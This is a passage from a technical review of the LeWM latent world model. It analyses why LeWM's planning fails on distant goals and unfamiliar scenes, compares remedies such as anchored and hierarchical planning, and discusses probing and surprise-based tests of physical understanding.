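SIGReg tests each position in the clips separately, so it doesn't constrain how the four embeddings within a clip relate to one another. The LeWM team suggests this freedom explains why LeWM's paths through latent space straighten during training on Push-T. The team calls this "temporal collapse", meaning that successive embeddings increasingly lie along a line while different scenes remain spread out. The prediction loss could encourage this, because steady movement along a line is easier to predict than a path that keeps turning. Straight paths could also help the planner, since the distance to a goal further along the line shrinks at every step.

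The team presents this as a hypothesis and did not test it by also applying SIGReg across time. Two-Room also shows that straight paths and faithful distances can conflict. The shortest route between the rooms bends at the door, and two points on opposite sides of the wall can be close together even though the dot must travel far to get from one to the other. An embedding that copied the dot's coordinates exactly, as in Klindt and colleagues' theorem, would keep both the bend and the misleadingly short distance across the wall.

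## Why does it fail on longer tasks and unfamiliar scenes?

A misleading distance between two rooms matters little if the agent can reach its goal with a single plan. LeWM plans 25 actions at a time, and most of its published tests use goals 25 steps away. When researchers move the goal farther along the recording, its success rate falls steeply.

### From 25 steps to 100

*LeWAM* reports training LeWM on four tasks and testing it at four distances. Two of the tasks are new here. In Scene, a robot arm handles a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, and in Puzzle it presses buttons on a three-by-three panel. Each test starts at the first frame of a recording. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) also varies the distance on Push-T, using its own protocol. The table gives LeWM's success rates in percent.

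| Task | Source | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Caselli and colleagues | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 | not reported |
| Push-T | *LeWAM* | 68.7 | 12.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| OGBench-Cube | *LeWAM* | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Scene | *LeWAM* | 44.7 | 31.3 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Puzzle | *LeWAM* | 10.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The 100% on OGBench-Cube came from tests that started at the first frame of a recording, while the published 74% came from tests that started at random moments, so the higher score is not an improvement. With random starts, LeWM reached 63.8% in the *LeWAM* experiments. At the first frame, the arm has probably not touched the cube yet, so a goal 25 steps later may require little more than moving the arm. A goal 50 steps later probably requires gripping the cube. If so, the drop to 0% reflects a change in the kind of task as well as its length.

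Navigation also gets harder with distance, although it involves no gripping or pushing. In the PointMaze-Medium maze, LeWM reached 50% of goals 50 steps away and 13% of goals 200 steps away, according to *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026).

### Mario and the first obstacle

*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes a similar failure in Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs through levels and jumps over obstacles. Bai reimplemented LeWM's architecture from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames from 280 episodes across 32 levels. Each action was the state of six controller buttons.

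The model did well on the tests that Bai first thought mattered. On episodes outside the training data, it predicted five steps ahead more accurately than strong baselines, and its predictions depended on the buttons pressed. A planner using the model moved Mario to within two and five pixels of nearby goals. But the planner could not reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle or steer him towards a single distant goal image.

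The prediction test was less demanding than it sounds, because its five steps cover only 25 frames, less than half a second of play. Good predictions over that time don't show that the model can predict where a long jump will end, and a planner can't tell from them whether jumping now will help it reach a goal much later.

### Why distance makes planning harder

One possible cause is that errors build up over a rollout. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) gives an example from Two-Room. In images decoded from LeWM's predicted embeddings, the dot drifted and never passed through the door, although it did in the recording. The paper's own model, which trains on predictions of different lengths, followed the recording closely and reached 68% of goals 100 steps away, compared with 36% for LeWM.

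That comparison somewhat favors the new model, because the researchers tried three planners with it and reported the best one for each task and distance. Their result for OGBench-Cube is weak evidence because success at 100 steps rose from 42% to 50%, while an idle agent scored 45% at that distance in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*.

Accumulated error also can't fully explain the decline under LeWM's standard planner, because its rollouts are five predictions long however far away the goal is, and every new plan starts from a fresh image. When the goal is too far away for any plan to reach, the planner can rely only on latent distance to choose between plans.

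That guide can fail even when everything else works. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), Liu, Fang and colleagues proved that a planner can get stuck although every prediction is exact and every search finds the lowest-cost plan. Their example places an agent on the curve (s, s²) and the goal at (2, 4). Each action raises s by at most 1/8, and a plan has five actions. The squared distance to the goal is:

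D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1, the distance is 18. The route to the goal first goes down to the bottom of the curve. One plan can reach no farther than s = −0.375, where the distance is 20.5. Every possible move increases the distance, so the planner stays put, and does so again each time it replans. It would have to plan 11 actions ahead to find a state closer to the goal than its starting point.

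*Graph Anchors* used recorded data to test how well LeWM's latent distances track progress toward a goal. Right beside the goal, a smaller distance usually meant real progress, but a few moves farther out it no longer indicated the right direction. Singh's *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about the rebuilt Two-Room model, which reached far fewer distant goals than near ones. Singh argues that a different planning objective would close this gap without any improvement to the model. The dot in that model tended to overshoot distant goals instead of stalling, so a bad objective doesn't always cause the same behaviour.

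Looking farther ahead would make the planner less dependent on these distances. But a plan of 100 actions on Push-T consists of 200 numbers instead of 50, so the search would be more likely to miss good plans. It also requires 20 successive predictions instead of five, which leaves more steps over which errors could build up.

### Did the search miss a good plan or reject it?

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, devised a way to tell two of these problems apart. They take a task on which the planner failed and for which they know a sequence of actions that works, and calculate the planner's cost for that sequence. If the cost is lower than for every plan the search tried, they call it a search failure, because the planner would have chosen the working sequence over those plans if the search had found it. If the search tried a plan with an equal or lower cost, they call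 it a scoring failure, because the cost did not favour the known solution.

They tested DINO-WM, the similar JEPA-WM, and models trained on real-robot data, but not LeWM. On Push-T, with goals 30 steps away, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. By contrast, on Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never had a lower cost than the plans the search had found.

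Plans can be scored badly because the distance is misleading or because the predictions are wrong. To find out which, Jia and colleagues ran the plans in the simulator and calculated the cost from images of the real outcomes. On Metaworld, this cost separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The same cost calculated from predicted outcomes scored 0.54, so the problem was the predictions rather than the distance.

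More search can't fix this, because picking the lowest of many costs favours plans whose cost is too low by mistake. Suppose N plans are about equally good and the errors in their costs are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The chosen plan then looks better than it is by about:

σ · √(2 ln N)

For the 9,000 plans in a full CEM search, this is 4.3σ. Searching four times as many plans raises it to 4.6σ without improving the real outcome. In the experiments, quadrupling the search improved real outcomes only where search failures were the main problem.

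The distance to the goal also affects how many failures come from scoring. When Jia and colleagues doubled that distance on Push-T, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures. They didn't run this diagnosis on LeWM, but other results suggest that scoring is its main problem with distant goals. In PointMaze-Medium, LeWM reached about as many goals 200 steps away with a stronger search (9%) as with the standard one (12%).

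### Aiming at a nearer target

If latent distances work only at short range, the planner can aim for a closer target. Liu and colleagues' method, Anchored Planning, does this with an unchanged LeWM and no extra training. It searches LeWM's training recordings for a stretch that begins like the current scene and ends like the goal. The frame five steps into that stretch becomes the target, and CEM looks for five actions that lead there. After those actions, the method looks for a new, shorter stretch.

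The table shows success rates in percent for goals 100 to 150 steps away, with 128 episodes per task.

| Method | OGBench-Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM's standard planner (25 actions per plan) | 15.6 | 7.0 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 26.6 |
| Five-action plans aimed at the final goal | 7.0 | 2.3 | 25.8 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Five-action plans aimed at a nearby recorded frame | 46.9 | 69.5 | 75.8 | 46.9 | 59.8 |
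| Copying actions from the best-matching recording | 82.0 | 51.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 83.0 |

Replacing the final goal with a nearby target, with no other changes, raised the average success rate of five-action plans from 9.2% to 59.8%. On every task, two rounds of CEM with a nearby target did better than 30 rounds with the final goal. The behaviour on Push-T fits the proof. All 89 successful runs with nearby targets moved away from the goal at some point, while 100 of the 125 failed runs that aimed at the final goal came to a standstill.

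But the last row shows that copying the recorded actions, without using LeWM's predictor, beat planning on three of the four tasks, so much of the solution was already in the recordings. The predictor was more useful when the recording no longer matched the situation. After five disruptive actions at the start of a Push-T test, copying succeeded 18.0% of the time. Using LeWM to choose among eight recorded action sequences raised this to 47.7%.

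Anchored Planning also receives the number of recorded steps between the start and the goal, which sets the length of the stretch it looks for. When the researchers kept that length fixed instead of shortening it as the agent advanced, the version that chooses among recorded actions scored 9.6%, down from 83.8%. A robot with only a photo of its goal would have to estimate how many steps remain.

*Graph Anchors* uses recordings in a similar way. It links the training frames into a map, finds the shortest path to the goal and aims for a point a few moves ahead on that path. In PointMaze-Medium, this raised success at 200 steps from 12% to 85% with the same model and search.

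### Learning which actions to try

The model that *LeWAM* introduces learns to propose actions and predict their results at the same time. It has about 17 million parameters, slightly more than LeWM, and both tasks shape its encoder. The proposals come from flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. During training, the method mixes a recorded action sequence A with noise ε:

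A⁽ˢ⁾ = (1 − s)ε + sA

Here, s is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes this mixture, recent embeddings, the goal and the number of steps remaining, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. At test time, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in eight small steps. Different noise produces different proposals, so the model can produce a route round either side of an obstacle instead of averaging the two.

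To plan, LeWAM alternates between proposing actions and predicting the next state. It then improves each complete plan with a few steps of gradient descent and carries out the first five actions of the best one.

With goals 100 steps away, LeWAM raised average success across Push-T, OGBench-Cube, Scene and Puzzle from LeWM's 10.9% to 46.2%. More than half of the gain came from OGBench-Cube, where LeWAM reached 82.0%. It reached 43.3% on Push-T and 56.0% on Scene, but only 3.3% on Puzzle, so long sequences of button presses remain almost entirely unsolved.

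LeWAM also makes 32.3 times as many plans per second as LeWM, but it replans every five actions, while LeWM's standard planner replans every 25. Per action carried out, LeWAM would be about 6.5 times faster. In the comparison, LeWM also ran 30 rounds of CEM on every task, although its standard setting is 10 outside Push-T.

Much of LeWAM's success comes from imitating the recordings. On goals 25 steps away, its proposals alone averaged 86.7% success over the four tasks, and planning raised this to 91.5%. Joint training doesn't improve the world model on every task. When the team tested the predictor separately by removing the proposals and planning with CEM, LeWAM beat LeWM on OGBench-Cube (86.0% to 63.8%) but lost on Push-T (84.0% to 92.4%).

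The team also ran LeWAM's policy on a real robot arm, without planning. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method.

Pham and Bera kept LeWM unchanged but replaced its CEM planner with LEAP. They were concerned that CEM can find plans that score well in the model but work poorly when executed. In one Push-T example, CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 for the expert's actions, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's.

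LEAP therefore evaluates each plan by its predicted physical state as well as its latent cost. A small network estimates the physical state, such as the block's position, from the last two predicted embeddings. The planner adds ten times the mean squared error of this state to the usual latent cost. It starts from a plan proposed by another trained network, refines it with a gradient method and limits the actions to an allowed range.

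LEAP raised average success on the four standard tasks from 77.5% to 94.8% and added only 0.08 seconds to planning time. The largest gain was on OGBench-Cube, from 62% to 100%. These goals were 25 steps away, so the result doesn't show that LEAP plans better over long distances. Pham and Bera state that LEAP inherits LeWM's limits on long rollouts and in unfamiliar scenes.

The state check also requires the goal as numbers, which a photo doesn't provide. In a separate test with 50 episodes per task, LEAP's success rate was 96.5% with the check and 91.0% without it, compared with 77.0% for LeWM's standard planner. Most of the gain therefore came from LEAP's other changes, such as the proposed starting plan and the gradient search.

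### Planning at several time scales

A second world model can also supply the nearby targets. *H-JEPA* (2026), by Zhang, Terver and colleagues, trains a stack of JEPAs, each of which predicts farther ahead than the one below. The higher levels drop fast-changing details that they can't predict over their longer time span and keep the slower ones. To plan, the top level searches for a route to the goal and passes the first predicted state on that route down as a subgoal, and the lowest level selects the actions.

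*CriticJEPA* (2026), by Liu, Fang and colleagues, examines how the H-JEPA planner fails in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The planner adjusts its plans with up to 90 steps of gradient descent. The researchers stopped this process at several points and ran the resulting plans from 720 saved situations. The actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten steps but was 23.4 after 90, even though the predicted error kept falling. Most of the extra computation therefore reduced the predicted error without improving the actual results.

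The long search also made plans hard to compare. Given eight plans from separate searches, the model picked the best one 12.0% of the time, about the same as chance. Given eight recorded action sequences instead, it picked the best one 27.0% of the time.

CriticJEPA therefore uses the world model mainly to evaluate plans. At each level, a trained network proposes many plans, the unchanged H-JEPA model predicts their results, and the planner chooses the best. A version that first improves each proposal with five gradient steps succeeded in 89.1% of AntMaze tests, compared with 67.6% for H-JEPA's own planner, and used 26 times less computation. Following a single proposal succeeded in only 44.7%, so selecting among proposals with the world model was important here.

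Adding levels doesn't always help. On Push-T, CriticJEPA reached 57.3% with two levels but 22.7% with three. Push-T episodes are short, so there are fewer usable clips for training the highest level.

These experiments all used H-JEPA models. When Caselli and colleagues added a higher level to LeWM itself, success still fell with distance in the simplest version. The search exploited errors in the new high-level predictor, as it can with the original one. The researchers got better subgoals by keeping the high-level search close to sequences from the training data.

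### Changed colours and shapes

LeWM can also fail on nearby goals if the scene looks different from its training images. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues changed one feature of Push-T at a time and tested the models without retraining them. The starts and goals came from recordings of random actions instead of expert play. Even with the scene unchanged, this lowered LeWM's success from 94% to 50.8%, so 50.8% is the baseline for the changed scenes.

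| Change to the scene | LeWM (%) | PLDM (%) | DINO-WM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the dot | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Colour of the target marker | 14.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Size of the dot | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Size of the block | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shape of the dot | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
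| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Recolouring the dot lowered LeWM's success to 12%, recolouring the background lowered it to 6%, and recolouring the marker that shows the usual target position lowered it to 14%, although none of these changes affects the physics. A new block shape also lowered success to 12%, but some loss is reasonable in that case because the shape changes how the block responds to a push.

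We can't tell from the table whether DINO-WM's pretrained encoder copes better with new colours. DINO-WM looks less sensitive to them, but its score had already fallen to 20% before anything in the scene changed. The scores for changed scenes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes each and a standard error of around 6 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

LeWM's success stayed high on pale and green backgrounds but collapsed on strong reds, blues and purples. The target marker in the training images is green, and the team suggests that LeWM relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task. The models tolerated a few distracting squares in the image, but success dropped quickly as the team added more.

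Nothing in LeWM's training discourages this, because the recordings show the task in only one set of colours and neither loss term rewards the encoder for giving a red block and a grey block similar embeddings. Singh encountered the same weakness by accident with the copy of Two-Room whose door was slightly out of place.

Prediction error is a poor warning sign of these failures. Maes and colleagues measured it on 256 episodes in each of four conditions, from expert training recordings to random actions with every feature of the scene changed. The average error rose as the conditions became less familiar, but within each condition, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

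The team concludes that unfamiliar input causes the failures, not the size of the prediction error. Another possible reason for the weak link between error and failure is that a planner only has to rank plans. An error that adds the same amount to every plan's cost doesn't change the ranking, while a much smaller error can make a bad plan look best. Averaging error over whole episodes doesn't distinguish these cases, so anyone choosing between trained models has to test them by planning, at the distances and in the scenes where the agent will work.

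## What does it know about physics?

A planning test measures physical knowledge only indirectly, because a plan can fail even when the model predicts every movement correctly. *LeWorldModel* therefore also tests whether small networks can read physical quantities from the model's embeddings, and whether its prediction error jumps when something impossible happens. LeWM does well on both tests, but neither covers much physics.

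### Reading quantities from an embedding

To train a probe, researchers freeze the encoder and embed images for which the simulator knows the true positions and angles. A linear probe estimates one of these quantities as a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₉₂z₁₉₂ + b

Here z₁ to z₁₉₂ are the numbers in the embedding, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. A linear probe works well only if the quantity grows steadily along a fixed direction in the latent space. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, which can also recover quantities that depend on the embedding in a non-linear way.

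Each cell in the table gives the correlation r between estimates and true values, first for a linear probe and then for a non-linear one. An r of 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Quantity | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: dot position | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.824 / 0.999 |
| Push-T: dot position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
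| Push-T: block position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Cube: gripper position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.996 / 0.999 |
| Cube: gripper opening | 0.938 / 0.976 | 0.876 / 0.967 | 0.943 / 0.982 |
| Cube: joint positions | 0.706 / 0.742 | 0.695 / 0.728 | 0.808 / 0.870 |
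| Cube: joint velocities | 0.095 / 0.386 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.763 / 0.852 |
| Cube: gripper yaw | 0.124 / 0.213 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.828 / 0.917 |
| Cube: cube yaw | 0.062 / 0.164 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.176 / 0.304 |

Probes can recover positions almost perfectly from LeWM's embeddings. On Push-T, they also do better with LeWM's embeddings than with PLDM's in every comparison, which fits LeWM's better planning on that task. The difference is clearest for the block's angle, where a linear probe explains about 81% of the variation with LeWM and 56% with PLDM.

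Correlation can miss errors because it ignores a constant offset or a wrong scale. DINO-WM's linear probe for the dot on Push-T has a slightly higher correlation than LeWM's, but its mean squared error is 1.888, compared with 0.052 for LeWM. Always guessing the average position would give an error of about 1. With non-linear probes, the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.003 and 0.004.

In the cube task, LeWM's embeddings contain little about the gripper's yaw, which is its rotation about the vertical axis. A non-linear probe recovers yaw well from DINO-WM's features, so the images do show it and LeWM's encoder discards it. That may contribute to LeWM's lower success rate on this task, because a gripper has to line up with the sides of a cube to grasp it.

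All three models score badly on the cube's own yaw, but this is a less fair test. If all its faces have the same colour, a cube looks identical after a quarter turn, so no encoder could tell 10 degrees from 100. The team concludes that compact embeddings have trouble with fine rotation, but the cube's symmetry could explain much of this result.

A high probe score also doesn't show that training gave the embedding a simple structure. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe recovered two hidden variables well from an untrained network with 1,024 outputs. With that many outputs, some weighted sum is likely to fit each variable. The paper recommends also testing the reverse, predicting the embedding from the physical quantities. This succeeds only if those quantities account for most of the embedding's variation. The LeWM team's probing results include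 neither a reverse test nor a comparison with an untrained encoder.

### What can one image reveal about speed?

LeWM's encoder embeds each image separately. Suppose two images show the block in the same place, but it is sliding left in one and right in the other. Without motion blur, the images are identical, so their embeddings are too. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, for any encoder of single images, however large, the embedding adds nothing about velocity once the positions are known.

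Positions can still carry some information about velocity without contradicting the proof. A fixed rule produced the cube recordings, so an arm in a given posture may usually be moving in the same direction. This could explain why a non-linear probe recovers some joint velocity from LeWM and much more from DINO-WM. The relationship would have to be mostly non-linear, because Zhang and colleagues found that a linear function of the true positions explains only about 0.2% of the variation in joint velocity.

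Zhang and colleagues also probed the released LeWM models for velocity in all four tasks. Linear probes did no better than chance, whether they used one, two or three embeddings. The result for one embedding follows from the proof, but the result for two or three is hard to believe, because two positions are enough to calculate how far something has moved and the embeddings contain position almost perfectly. In the rebuilt Two-Room model, Singh found that a linear probe on two consecutive embeddings explained 93% of the variation in the summed actions between them, which determine the dot's movement. The null result for several embeddings may therefore come from the probe or its labels rather than from LeWM.

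On Push-T and OGBench-Cube, LeWM's predictor can infer velocity from its three input embeddings. But the planner starts each search from a single image, so the first prediction has no information about how things are already moving. The goal is also a single image, so the planner can't distinguish stopping at the goal from passing through it.

This matters little on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues found that the released simulator applies maximum damping, so the block doesn't keep gliding after a push. When they removed the damping and compared pairs of scenes with opposite velocities, the true outcomes were more than 230 pixels apart within six seconds. LeWM's two predictions differed by less than 1% of that distance. The test is hard for the model because nothing in its recordings glides freely.

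The TI-JEPA model adds a second code for motion, computed from the differences between successive embeddings. In a task that required stopping at the goal, it finished closer to the goal than a single-image baseline, by 55% with a pendulum and 64% with a pole balanced on a cart.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested whether velocity errors spoil longer predictions. They trained LeWM and two models that learn from rewards, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and Reacher. They then rolled each model forward through a recorded action sequence and compared its predicted embeddings with those computed from the real images.

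No model's rollouts accurately followed the true motion. In the cart task, predictions from images diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. In most conditions, the error of non-linear probes was 0% to 7% of that of a probe trained on shuffled labels for positions, compared with 3% to 22% for velocities. The two reward-trained models could still earn high rewards, perhaps because their policies had learned to compensate for inaccurate rollouts. LeWM has no policy, so it depends on accurate rollouts, and its own were not accurate enough to earn high rewards.

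### Turning embeddings back into pictures

As a visual check, the LeWM team separately trained a decoder, which reconstructs the scene clearly from the encoder's 192-number summary. The team also decoded rollouts that started from three real images. On Push-T, the decoded dot and block closely followed the real ones. On OGBench-Cube, the layout and the cube's movement were right, but the gripper's orientation became wrong later in the rollout, which is consistent with the low probe scores for yaw.

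The decoder in *Mind the Gap* also recovered the main shapes and the agent's position from both real and predicted embeddings, though its reconstructions from predicted embeddings were moderately worse.

A decoder can draw a sharp picture from an embedding that holds little information, because the background never changes in these tasks and the decoder can memorise it during training. To draw a Push-T scene, it then needs only the positions of the dot and the block and the block's angle. The pictures confirm that the embedding contains these quantities, which the probes had already shown.

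### Straighter paths through latent space

The team also measured how straight an episode's path through latent space is. The idea comes from a hypothesis in neuroscience that the brain represents a changing scene as a nearly straight path. If vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ is the step from one embedding to the next, the measure is:

S = average of (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two consecutive steps. It is 1 if the path continues straight, 0.71 if it turns 45 degrees, 0 if it turns 90 degrees and −1 if it reverses. The average covers every pair of consecutive steps in every clip of a batch.

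On Push-T, the straightness of LeWM's latent paths (S) rose throughout training and ended well above PLDM's, although no term in LeWM's loss rewards straightness. The team attributes the rise to the fact that SIGReg does not constrain the order of the embeddings. PLDM's temporal similarity term penalises long steps, which encourages straight paths only indirectly. The result is weak evidence that LeWM has learned physics, because a dot moving at constant velocity already traces a straight path in ordinary coordinates.

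### Surprise in infants and models

Developmental psychologists study what infants know about objects by measuring how long they look at things. In a typical experiment, an infant watches two scenes, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, researchers infer that it violated an expectation. Infants may also look longer at something merely because it is new or eye-catching, so researchers match the scenes closely and familiarise the infants with the setting first.

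For a model that predicts the future, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time and call this error surprise. The measurement requires no extra training.

The LeWM team ran this test in three tasks, comparing an ordinary episode with one in which an object suddenly changed colour and one in which something jumped to a random position. The dot jumped in Two-Room, the dot and the block in Push-T, and the cube in OGBench-Cube. The table shows where surprise rose significantly.

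| Model | Event | Two-Room | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Jump | yes | yes | yes |
| LeWM | Colour change | no | no | no |
| PLDM | Jump | yes | yes | not consistently |
| PLDM | Colour change | yes | yes | not consistently |
| DINO-WM | Jump | yes | yes | no |
| DINO-WM | Colour change | yes | yes | no |

LeWM's surprise rose significantly after physical changes in every task (p < 0.01). Colour changes also raised it somewhat, but not significantly. The team concludes that LeWM is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

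DINO-WM's weak response on OGBench-Cube may come from averaging. It predicts about 200 vectors per image, and a small cube affects only a few of them. LeWM predicts a single vector, which depends heavily on the cube's position.

### How much physics does a jump require?

A model could pass the jump test without learning how anything moves. For example, a predictor could always output the current embedding unchanged. Its surprise would then be the distance between successive embeddings. If the encoder records position, that distance is small while objects move normally and large when one jumps.

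LeWM has also learned to predict movement that matches the agent's actions. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested it on the same images with either the correct actions or reversed ones. On Push-T, with actions at three-quarters of full strength, the average prediction error was 0.008 for the correct actions and 0.25 for the reversed ones.

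But LeWM also reacts strongly to colour. In the same study, shifting the hue of a motionless scene by 60 degrees gave an error of about 0.90. In 233 of 256 episodes, painting the block the same blue as the dot raised the error more than painting it an orange equally far from its original colour. LeWM may use colour to tell the objects apart, which would fit its poor planning in recoloured scenes. These results conflict with the idea that its surprise is mainly a response to physics, although the hue shift differs from the team's test with recoloured objects.

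The colour change is also an odd choice for a non-physical control. Objects don't normally change colour on their own, and some tests of intuitive physics treat a sudden colour change as an impossible event that a model should detect. By that standard, LeWM failed half of the team's test.

The test shows that LeWM detects breaks in the kind of continuity it was trained to predict. The team did not test gravity, solidity, occlusion (one object hiding another) or object permanence (the expectation that a hidden object still exists). Two-Room could have provided a simple test of solidity. If the dot slid slowly through the wall, its movement would be continuous but impossible, and surprise would rise only if the model had learned that the wall blocks the dot.

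### V-JEPA and hidden objects

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested these principles on V-JEPA, Meta's larger model trained on natural video. The test used pairs of videos that differed only in whether an event was possible. V-JEPA was correct if its surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

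V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple synthetic scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. These results support LeCun's case for predicting embeddings, but the models also differed in their training data, so the prediction target may not explain the whole gap.

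The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a somewhat smaller V-JEPA on each principle, with the accuracy of untrained networks in brackets. A dash means the study reports no result.

| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Continuity | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | – |
| Constant shape | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
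| Constant colour | – | no significant gain | – |
| Support | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9 (55.3) | no significant gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Solidity | – | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Collision | – | no significant gain | – |

V-JEPA beat the untrained networks on object permanence in all three benchmarks, but showed no significant gain on solidity or collisions. It handles some interactions between objects, since its highest score was for support. Garrido and colleagues suspect that its low frame rate makes precise events such as collisions hard to follow. They also found that training on only 128 hours of video was enough for above-chance accuracy on IntPhys.

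These are V-JEPA's best scores, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy for each principle. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA scored 50.7% on GRASP with one fixed setting, which is no better than guessing. The paper's own model, which also learns from physical measurements recorded over time, scored 57.8% with the same setting.

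### A harder benchmark

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, leaving little room for improvement, so *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with 1,416 videos. It tests object permanence, constant shape, continuity and solidity in realistic scenes, where objects disappear behind others or leave the view as the camera moves.

Each scene has four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one example, a ball rolls down a path. In the possible videos, it hits a brick and changes direction, or rolls straight on because the path is clear. In the impossible ones, it rolls straight on despite the brick, or suddenly changes direction on a clear path. A model therefore can't succeed by always rating the same kind of movement as more plausible.

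| System | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| PhiZero | – | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 |

V-JEPA fell from near-perfect accuracy to little better than guessing. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run, so even these low scores are somewhat inflated. On separate videos whose answers they kept secret, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%.

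PhiZero's score comes from *PhiZero* (July 2026). The model turns each video into a sequence of symbols and picks the video whose sequence it rates as more likely. It outperformed every other system in the paper's comparison, which did not include V-JEPA 2. The general-purpose models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

A model's features may contain information about physics that its surprise doesn't show, so researchers have also trained probes on those features to tell possible from impossible videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 for both video generators and encoders. Hristov and colleagues got 57.9% from a linear probe on V-JEPA 2. Probing the same features gave 97.7% accuracy at identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a video had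 received, so appearance was far easier to read from them than physical possibility.

LeWM has no score on any of these benchmarks. Its predictor needs the agent's actions as input, which the videos don't provide, and the recordings it learned from contain nothing like these scenes.

### Is prediction error really surprise?

Prediction error also rises when an ordinary event is hard to predict. Hristov and colleagues separated the two causes with simulated videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. A real ball would stop on the platform and fall through the opening, so each outcome is normal in one case and impossible in the other.

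V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the opening and on the platform. Over the opening, the model therefore appeared to understand support. On the platform, however, its error was lower when the ball passed through solid material than when it landed. The team then used separate scenes to set a fixed error threshold for flagging videos as impossible. This threshold distinguished possible from impossible videos with 53.9% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

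The error may also arise in a part of the image away from the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole image. For a V-JEPA model early in training, the two measures gave different answers for 43 of 150 video pairs. In 19 of these, the error over the whole image indicated the right video, while the error at the violation indicated the wrong one. By the end of training, the two measures gave the same answer for about 89% of pairs.

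The same check is impossible with LeWM, because it represents the whole image with one vector. Its error shows that something was unexpected, but not where.

### Teaching the model physical states

If prediction alone leaves physical information out of the embedding, training can ask for it directly. Man, Chen and Guo (2026), in *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models*, did this in October 2026 with G-JEPA. It keeps LeWM's basic design and adds three terms to the loss:

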